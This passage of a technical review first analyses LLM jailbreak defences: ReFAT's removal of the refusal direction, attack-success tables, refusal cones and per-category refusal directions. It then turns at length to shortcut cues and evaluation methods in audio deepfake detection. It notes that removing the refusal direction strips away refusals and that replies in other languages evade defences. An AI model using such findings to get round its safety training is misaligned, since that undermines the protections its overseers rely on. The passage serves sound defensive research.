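This replaces the search for the worst perturbation in adversarial training with a single fixed operation. To justify the shortcut, Yu and colleagues compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions and found that it was among the most harmful when taken from the last few layers. This test is weak because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions rarely affects refusal much, and an optimised attack might do far more damage.

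The table gives the percentage of 400 harmful requests that each attack got the model to answer. "Refusal training" uses the same examples but never removes the direction.

| Model and training | Optimised strings | Rewriting by another model | Genetic search | Human-written templates | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 |
| Refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 |
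| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B, none | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| Refusal training | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
| ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B, none | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
| Refusal training | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 44.2 |
| ReFAT | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 18.8 |

The last column shows the results for matched training, and the other four measure transfer. ReFAT used no jailbreak prompts, yet it reduced the success of nearly every attack, most clearly those using optimised strings. Refusal training barely helped against optimised strings, so the protection must come from removing the direction. Against human-written templates, refusal training alone achieved most of the gain on Mistral and all of it on Gemma.

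On Mistral, ReFAT worked better against optimised strings than a defence trained on such strings, which still let 22.7% of these attacks succeed. The gain ratio was 1.15. ReFAT also needed about 1,700 times fewer passes through the network, and the models remained almost as willing to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous.

This is stronger evidence for a shared target than the jailbreak vectors provide, because a general increase in refusals would have shown up on those harmless questions. But some optimised strings still worked, often by getting the model to answer in another language or in very informal English. Yu and colleagues computed the direction from ordinary English instructions and suggest using more varied ones.

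### More than one direction

Later studies found that refusal doesn't depend on a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found whole cones of them, sets of the form

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

in which the $b_i$ are at right angles to one another and every combination controls refusal. Two directions at right angles may still depend on each other, because removing one in an early layer can change how strongly the other appears later. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also searched for directions that stay unaffected when the model loses the others, and found several.

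Refusals for different reasons also have different directions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed one for each of 11 categories, such as hate speech, professional advice and questions too vague to answer. Most pairs had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers removed each direction in turn, as well as one computed from a mixture of all 11 categories, and counted how many refusals disappeared. The figures are percentages:

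| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective single category | 0.9 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Most effective single category | 73.5 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Mixture of all categories | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

The mixed direction works far better than most single-category directions, so the categories must share a part that averaging over one category captures poorly. The choice of requests used to compute the direction therefore matters for a defence like ReFAT. This is consistent with ReFAT's failures in other languages.

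Adding a direction is much less selective than removing one. Adding any of the 11 made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse, but also at least 93% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals, which ranged from moral objections to statements that the model has no body. This strengthens the doubt about jailbreak vectors. Many different vectors can push a model towards refusal, so it isn't surprising that a vector from one jailbreak stops another.

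Recognising harm and refusing may also be separate steps. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Under some jailbreaks, the model still represented the request as harmful but no longer refused it. Training against attacks on one step might give little protection against attacks on the other.

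### Old techniques in new combinations

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) explains transfer through the attacks themselves rather than the model's activations. It proposes that new jailbreaks mostly recombine a limited set of older techniques, so a model trained on many combinations of those techniques should also withstand later attacks. For its held-out test, it takes the techniques from attacks published earlier and checks how well they account for later ones.

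The two explanations predict different results for ReFAT. If protection came only from practice with the techniques, a ReFAT model, which trains on no jailbreaks, should have gained little more than refusal training provides. Its large gains against optimised strings favour the shared-direction explanation. The recombination account better explains the failures, since the training never covered the technique of answering in another language. Both could be partly right, because a technique may be effective precisely when it weakens the refusal direction.

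A researcher could tell the two explanations apart by grouping jailbreaks both by technique and by effect on activations, then training a defence on one jailbreak at a time. If protection spread mainly to attacks with similar effects on activations, however different their wording, that would support the shared direction. If it spread mainly to attacks that use the same techniques, the recombination account would be the better guide to what a defender should train on. The test attacks would have to be new to the defence, because success against a fixed list can overstate protection. *Steering Beyond the Support* reports that defences which adjust activations using a fixed set of jailbreaks fail on unseen ones.

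## What a transfer table shows about the cues a detector uses

A transfer table can support a conclusion about which cues a detector uses only together with other evidence, because quite different changes to a detector can produce the same gain. Explanations of cross-attack transfer often assume that if training on one perturbation protects against another, the detector must rely on a particular cue. In *DeePen*, for example, Müller and colleagues infer from the transfer between pitch-shift and time-stretch that their detector mostly responds to pitch.

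### What the inference requires

The argument starts with a list of the operations that A and B perform, including their side effects. X must be something that both change. The argument also needs a control that either changes X by other means or repeats the other operations without changing X. The pitch explanation fails at the first step because the time-stretch in *DeePen* keeps the pitch constant.

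A control is useful because the gain usually fits rival explanations too. Suppose a detector that relies on X would show the gain with probability 0.9, and a detector that fits a rival explanation would show it with probability 0.6. Observing the gain then multiplies the odds in favour of X by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If a control would succeed with probability 0.9 under X and 0.1 under the rival explanation, its success multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9.

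Retraining also changes the detector, so the gains describe the effect of training, while the baseline accuracies describe the original detector. After training on A, a detector that used X may have stopped using it, learned to discount X only when it recognises A's traces, or found a new cue that survives both manipulations. Any of these changes would raise accuracy against B.

Training can create a cue when only one class is altered. *Beyond Silence* (Shim, Sahidullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers applied MP3 compression only to the genuine recordings, in both training and testing. The equal error rate was 0%. When they instead compressed only the fakes in the test set, it exceeded 99%, because the detector had learned to treat compression as a sign of genuine speech. In their own experiment, Shim and colleagues added noise only to the genuine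 training recordings, and the equal error rate on unaltered speech rose from 1.59% to 71.02%.

Müller and colleagues prevented such an obvious shortcut by altering both classes, but the choice of label still matters when a manipulation resembles synthesis. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) studies speech that a neural codec has compressed and rebuilt. If the codec was designed for compression, labelling the rebuilt speech "fake" can make a detector reject genuine speech. If it was designed for synthesis, "fake" works better than "genuine" because the detector can use the codec's traces. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) also finds that detectors trained on rebuilt speech labelled "fake" learn to associate codec traces with fakes. The same recordings could therefore produce different rows in a transfer table, depending on their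 labels.

### Gains from a shifted threshold

Most manipulations in *DeePen* make the detector call genuine speech fake. Any retraining that lowers the scores of all recordings will help against many of these manipulations at once, even if the detector gets no better at telling genuine speech from fake.

Training on background music, for example, raised accuracy against the high-pass filter by 4.1 points. The detector accepted 26.6% of filtered genuine speech instead of 2.0%, but it also accepted 16.8% of filtered fakes instead of 0.4%. Signal detection theory has a measure that can reveal such cases:

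$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(g) - \Phi^{-1}(s)$$

Here $g$ is the share of genuine recordings the detector accepts, $s$ is the share of fakes it accepts, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, $d'$ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations, and moving the threshold doesn't change it. Applied to the published percentages for ASVspoof, it gives:

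| Tested on | Trained on | Genuine accepted (%) | Fakes accepted (%) | Accuracy (%) | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-pass | No manipulation | 2.0 | 0.4 | 50.8 | 0.60 |
| High-pass | Background music | 26.6 | 16.8 | 54.9 | 0.34 |
| High-pass | High-pass | 96.6 | 22.4 | 87.1 | 2.58 |
| Pitch-shift | No manipulation | 11.0 | 1.0 | 55.0 | 1.10 |
| Pitch-shift | Pitch-shift | 92.6 | 36.4 | 78.1 | 1.80 |
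| Pitch-shift | Time-stretch | 87.4 | 29.2 | 79.1 | 1.69 |

Music training made the detector more accurate on filtered speech, even though it apparently separated the classes less well, so a shifted threshold could explain that whole gain but can't explain the gain from high-pass training.

Pitch-shift falls in between. Separation improved after training on either pitch-shift or time-stretch, so some of the transfer is real. But with a $d'$ of 1.10 and the best possible threshold, the original detector would have been right about 71% of the time. Moving the threshold for pitch-shifted speech might therefore have produced about 16 of the 23.1 points that matched training gained. This estimate is rough because it assumes the scores follow bell curves and depends on about one missed fake in a hundred. The equal error rate or the AUC, computed from the detector's scores, would give a more reliable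 estimate.

### Extra data, ceilings and chance

Augmentation can make a detector less sensitive to changes in general, including changes that the augmentation doesn't contain. Shim and colleagues tested a detector called AASIST-L with altered genuine recordings and unaltered fakes. Its equal error rate rose from 1.39% to 35.50% with noise, 8.78% with MP3 compression and 6.73% with loudness normalisation. After training with RawBoost, an augmentation method that uses noise and filters, these three rates fell to 13.27%, 3.96% and 2.38%. RawBoost includes neither MP3 compression nor loudness normalisation.

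Something similar may have happened in the high-pass column of *DeePen*. Training on recordings with added silence gained 5.5 points against the filter, about as much as training on pitch-shift (5.4) or time-stretch (5.8), although adding silence removes no frequencies. The median gain from the sixteen unmatched trainings was about 4.5 points. Subtracting a column's median gives a better estimate of the gain specific to one pair. This roughly halves the 8.8 points that Gaussian noise training gained against the filter, but barely changes the 24.1 points that time-stretch training gained against pitch-shift, because the median in that column is close to zero. A better control would be to retrain the baseline on an equal number of additional unaltered recordings and measure all gains relative to that retrained baseline.

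High baseline accuracy can cause the opposite mistake by hiding transfer that exists. The baseline detector was 99.3% accurate on equalised speech, so training that halved its errors would raise accuracy by only 0.35 percentage points. Four of the seventeen columns have baseline accuracies above 98%, which leaves almost no room for a gain in 64 of the 272 off-diagonal cells. Reporting the baseline error rate beside each gain would expose the problem, and stronger settings of the manipulation could solve it. High baseline accuracy does show that the original detector withstands the manipulation, so it can be evidence that the detector doesn't rely on a cue the manipulation changes.

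With 272 cells, some gains will also look meaningful by chance. Even if no training affected other attacks, a test at the usual 5% level would flag about 14 cells. Pitch-shift training gained 5.2 points against MP3 compression on ASVspoof, two thirds of the matched gain, but lost 0.5 points on MLAAD. Both manipulations process sound frequency by frequency, so it would be easy to invent a shared cue to explain the ASVspoof gain. An accuracy near 90% measured on 200 recordings has a standard error of about two points, and averaging five training runs doesn't remove it if every run uses the same test recordings.

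The spread between runs and a paired test on each recording would show how uncertain a cell is. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction then limits the expected share of false findings. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and accepts the first $k$ results, where $q$ is the tolerated share of false findings, such as 5%. Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, apply it to comparisons between speech generators and also report effect sizes, because a very large test set can make trivial differences significant. A repeat on a second collection helps too, and the transfer between pitch-shift and time-stretch passes that test easily. For attacks that follow a detector's gradients, researchers also need to rule out gradient masking.

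### Silence that gave the answer away

Researchers can also look for a cue in the data, then see how removing it affects the detector. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, noticed that genuine recordings in ASVspoof 2019 tend to begin and end with longer silences than fakes do. This is probably because developers of speech generators trim silence from their training data.

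They gave a small neural network only one number per recording, the duration of the opening silence. It reached an equal error rate of 15.1% on the test set, where guessing would give 50%. They then trained larger detectors with and without the silences:

| Detector | Equal error rate with silence (%) | With silence trimmed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.9 | 27.2 |
| CNN | 7.5 | 26.3 |
| LSTM | 8.3 | 27.3 |
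| RawNet2 | 3.6 | 15.5 |

When they trained an LSTM on untrimmed speech and trimmed only the test recordings, its error rate rose from 7.4% to 35.3%.

The one-number network shows that duration predicts the label, but not that the larger detectors use it. Trimming the silences shows that these detectors use something in them, but that could be background noise that a speech generator fails to imitate, which would be a legitimate cue. Together, the two experiments make a strong case that duration matters, though lengthening or shortening natural silence without changing its sound would be a more direct test.

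Removing a shortcut doesn't guarantee that a detector will learn a good cue in its place. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) reports that detectors retrained without silence still performed poorly on fakes from unfamiliar generators. Wang and colleagues, who organised ASVspoof 5, removed opening and closing silences from its evaluation set.

### Controlled edits and a causal graph

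Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, turned this kind of experiment into a general method. Their causal graph divides what a detector can hear, besides the speech itself, into three parts:

- Synthesis traces, such as phase errors from a vocoder, come from the process that generated the speech.
- Accidents of the dataset, such as short silences or a particular loudness, come from how someone prepared the recordings.
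- Channel effects, such as telephone compression, can affect genuine and fake speech alike.

They define a shortcut as an accident of the dataset that predicts the label in the training data and that the detector has encoded. To check whether a feature predicts the label, they compared the distributions of eleven acoustic measurements in genuine and fake speech. To check whether the detector had encoded it, they edited test recordings in thirteen ways and measured how the detector's errors changed. The edits cut frequency bands, lowered the sampling rate, added noise, changed the peak level, or inserted four seconds of silence or noise before or after the speech.

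They measured errors as a detection cost, a weighted sum of missed fakes and false alarms, and reported its relative increase

$$\delta = \frac{C_{\text{edited}} - C_{\text{clean}}}{C_{\text{clean}}}$$

with the threshold fixed at its best value for clean recordings. The largest effects of added non-speech came from a detector trained with RawBoost. Another detector, trained with a wider set of augmentations that included trimming silence, seemed almost immune. The table shows what happened when they put four seconds of noise before each fake. The last column follows from the other two:

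| Training augmentation | Test set | Clean cost | $\delta$ | Cost after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawBoost | ASVspoof 2019 | 0.004 | 65.95 | 0.27 |
| RawBoost | ASVspoof 2021 | 0.302 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Wider set | ASVspoof 2019 | 0.203 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Wider set | ASVspoof 2021 | 0.442 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The value of 66 is so large mainly because the clean cost is tiny. In absolute terms, the edit raised the RawBoost detector's cost by 0.26 and the other detector's by 0.09 on the 2019 data. This difference is still clear and supports the claim that silence is a shortcut. But Rubio and colleagues go too far in calling the second detector "fully decoupled" from that shortcut, since its cost still rose and ended up no lower than the RawBoost detector's.

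Rubio and colleagues also note that $\delta$ fell from 66 to 0.67 between the two test sets, which they attribute to the removal of silence from genuine recordings in the 2021 data. But the absolute increase shrank only from 0.26 to 0.20. The results fit their explanation better when the edit applies to both classes, where the RawBoost detector's cost rose by 0.26 in 2019 and fell by 0.06 in 2021.

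Because the threshold was fixed, we can't tell how much of the damage is a shift in scores. The detector also receives only about four seconds of audio, so adding four seconds at the start could push most of the speech out of its input, depending on whether the researchers cut the recordings to length before or after the edit. Adding noise after the speech avoids this problem and still gave a $\delta$ of 44.

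Spectral edits are harder to interpret. Removing everything below 2,000 Hz from both classes greatly increased the cost for all five detectors, with $\delta$ between 3.8 and 71 on the 2019 data. The edit may have removed either a shortcut or real synthesis traces. Rubio and colleagues favour the second reading because every detector got worse. However, all five had trained on ASVspoof 2019, so they could have learned the same low-frequency shortcut from it.

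### Later processing can hide or imitate synthesis traces

The method assumes that no later processing "can alter" the traces left by synthesis. Rubio and colleagues allow that processing may mask these traces, so they treat spectral edits with caution. The assumption is true of a recording's history, since a filter can't change which machine produced the speech. But a detector has access only to the sound wave, where processing can also add traces that resemble those of synthesis.

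Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, measured both effects by compressing one class at a time. They first paired compressed genuine speech with unaltered fakes, where a high equal error rate means that compression makes genuine speech resemble fakes. They then paired unaltered genuine speech with compressed fakes, where a high rate means that compression hides the evidence of synthesis.

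At low bitrates, the codecs DAC and EnCodec did badly on the first test and well on the second, so they mainly imitated synthesis. X-Codec showed the opposite pattern. AASIST's equal error rate was 63.5% when DAC compressed both classes to 0.5 kilobits per second. Kim and colleagues then adapted DAC to preserve the evidence AASIST uses, which lowered the error rate to 13.7% at the same bitrate. The adapted codec also helped RawNet2, which was not used in the adaptation, so both detectors probably use some of the evidence it preserves.

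Genuine speech that passes through a vocoder is an even simpler counterexample, because it picks up the vocoder's traces. Researchers don't agree on how to label it. *AUDDT* (Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025), a collection of detection tests, classifies such recordings as "vocoded real", because the vocoder leaves the words and the speaker's manner unchanged.

The premise is reasonable for silence added outside the speech, provided the speech stays within the detector's input, but it would be misleading for pitch-shift and time-stretch. If the phase vocoder imitates synthesis, a detector that rejects pitch-shifted genuine speech may be responding to traces like those that synthesis leaves. The difficulty would then be that the two processes leave similar traces, and calling this a shortcut would wrongly suggest a fault in the training data.

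### What attribution can and cannot show

An attribution method divides a detector's score among the parts of its input. Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, used integrated gradients, which moves gradually from a reference input $h'$ to the actual input $h$ and adds up how much each part changes the score $F$ along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (h_i - h'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(h' + \alpha(h-h')\big)}{\partial h_i}\, d\alpha$$

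For the toy detector with the score $0.9a + 0.1b$, a fake with $a = b = 2$ and a reference of zero, the method credits 1.8 to $a$ and 0.2 to $b$. The credits always add up to the difference between the fake's score and the reference's score.

Staněk and colleagues studied three detectors that share a front end, WavLM, and have similar error rates on ASVspoof 5. They estimated how much each moment of a recording influenced a detector's output, using the average of genuine speech as the reference input. Three researchers then described what they heard and saw at the most influential moments in 100 recordings. AASIST seemed to depend on background sound and unusually clean silence, CA-MHFA on brief faults in speech sounds such as "s", and SLS on word boundaries and missing frequencies. Natural breathing often counted as evidence of genuine speech for all three detectors.

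They then tested these descriptions on the full evaluation set by masking parts of the input. The last column uses each detector's original threshold:

| Detector | Part masked | Equal error rate before (%) | After (%) | Fakes accepted at old threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | Silence | 4.06 | 5.08 | 99.99 |
| CA-MHFA | Silence | 5.26 | 5.32 | 5.50 |
| SLS | Silence | 3.98 | 4.54 | 47.01 |
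| AASIST | Loud speech sounds | 4.06 | 17.81 | 22.41 |
| CA-MHFA | Loud speech sounds | 5.26 | 5.17 | 5.12 |
| SLS | Loud speech sounds | 3.98 | 4.03 | 5.64 |

Masking silence made AASIST pass almost every fake at its old threshold, an effect Staněk and colleagues call catastrophic. But the equal error rate rose by only one point, so with an adjusted threshold AASIST could still separate fakes from genuine speech nearly as well. The mask replaced silence with something close to average genuine silence, which would push every score towards "genuine". The result shows that silence affects AASIST's score, but not that AASIST depends on silence to tell the two apart.

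Masking loud speech sounds hardly affected CA-MHFA, which supposedly relies on speech sounds, but badly degraded the performance of AASIST, which supposedly relies on silence. Staněk and colleagues suggest that the mask left an unnatural edit that AASIST detected, and that CA-MHFA used other consonants instead. Both explanations are plausible, and a mask aimed at loud sounds may also miss many "s" sounds. But these explanations came after the results were known, and the experiment does not confirm that CA-MHFA relies on speech sounds.

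*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that integrated gradients and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at determining how a sufficiently flexible model responds to a change in one feature. For example, suppose a detector's score depends on one cue, which is 0 in the reference and 2 in the recording. In one detector, the score rises steadily from 0 to 2 as the cue does. In another, the score stays at 0 until the cue reaches 0.9, rises to 2 by the time the cue reaches 1.1, and then stays there. Integrated gradients gives the cue a credit of 2 in both detectors, but lowering the cue to 1.5 reduces the first score to 1.5 and leaves the second at 2. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that running the model many times on changed inputs can measure its response more reliably.

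Attribution is also better for locating the evidence than for identifying it. Taylor and colleagues, who used another attribution method on individual speech sounds, caution that a highlighted sound may only coincide with the property that matters. Attribution is therefore more useful for choosing which edits to try than for confirming a cue.

### Combining the three kinds of evidence

A researcher who wants to identify a cue from a transfer table could proceed as follows:

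1. List the operations in each manipulation from its source code. Before training anything, write down which pairs should protect each other under each proposed cue.
2. Choose strengths at which the baseline makes a fair number of errors, and record whether it misjudges genuine recordings, fakes or both.
3. Train on each manipulation several times. Add one detector trained on extra unaltered data, and others trained on controls that separate the proposed cues.
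4. For every cell, report both kinds of error, the AUC and the accuracy at a threshold chosen on separate data. Correct for the number of cells and repeat the test on another collection.
5. For the pairs that remain, edit the suspected cue X directly, in one class at a time, and run both the original and the retrained detector. Use attribution to help choose the edits.
6. Repeat with a second edit that changes X in another way, in case the first one hid or imitated synthesis traces.

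The fifth step addresses the problem that retraining changes the detector. Its possible results have different meanings:

| Does editing X harm the original? | Does it harm the retrained detector? | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Training reduced the detector's dependence on X |
| Yes | Yes | The protection came mainly from something else |
| No | No | X probably doesn't explain the transfer |
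| No | Yes | Training made the detector depend on X |

For pitch-shift and time-stretch, X could be the traces of the phase vocoder, and the edit could be a stretch followed by its reversal.
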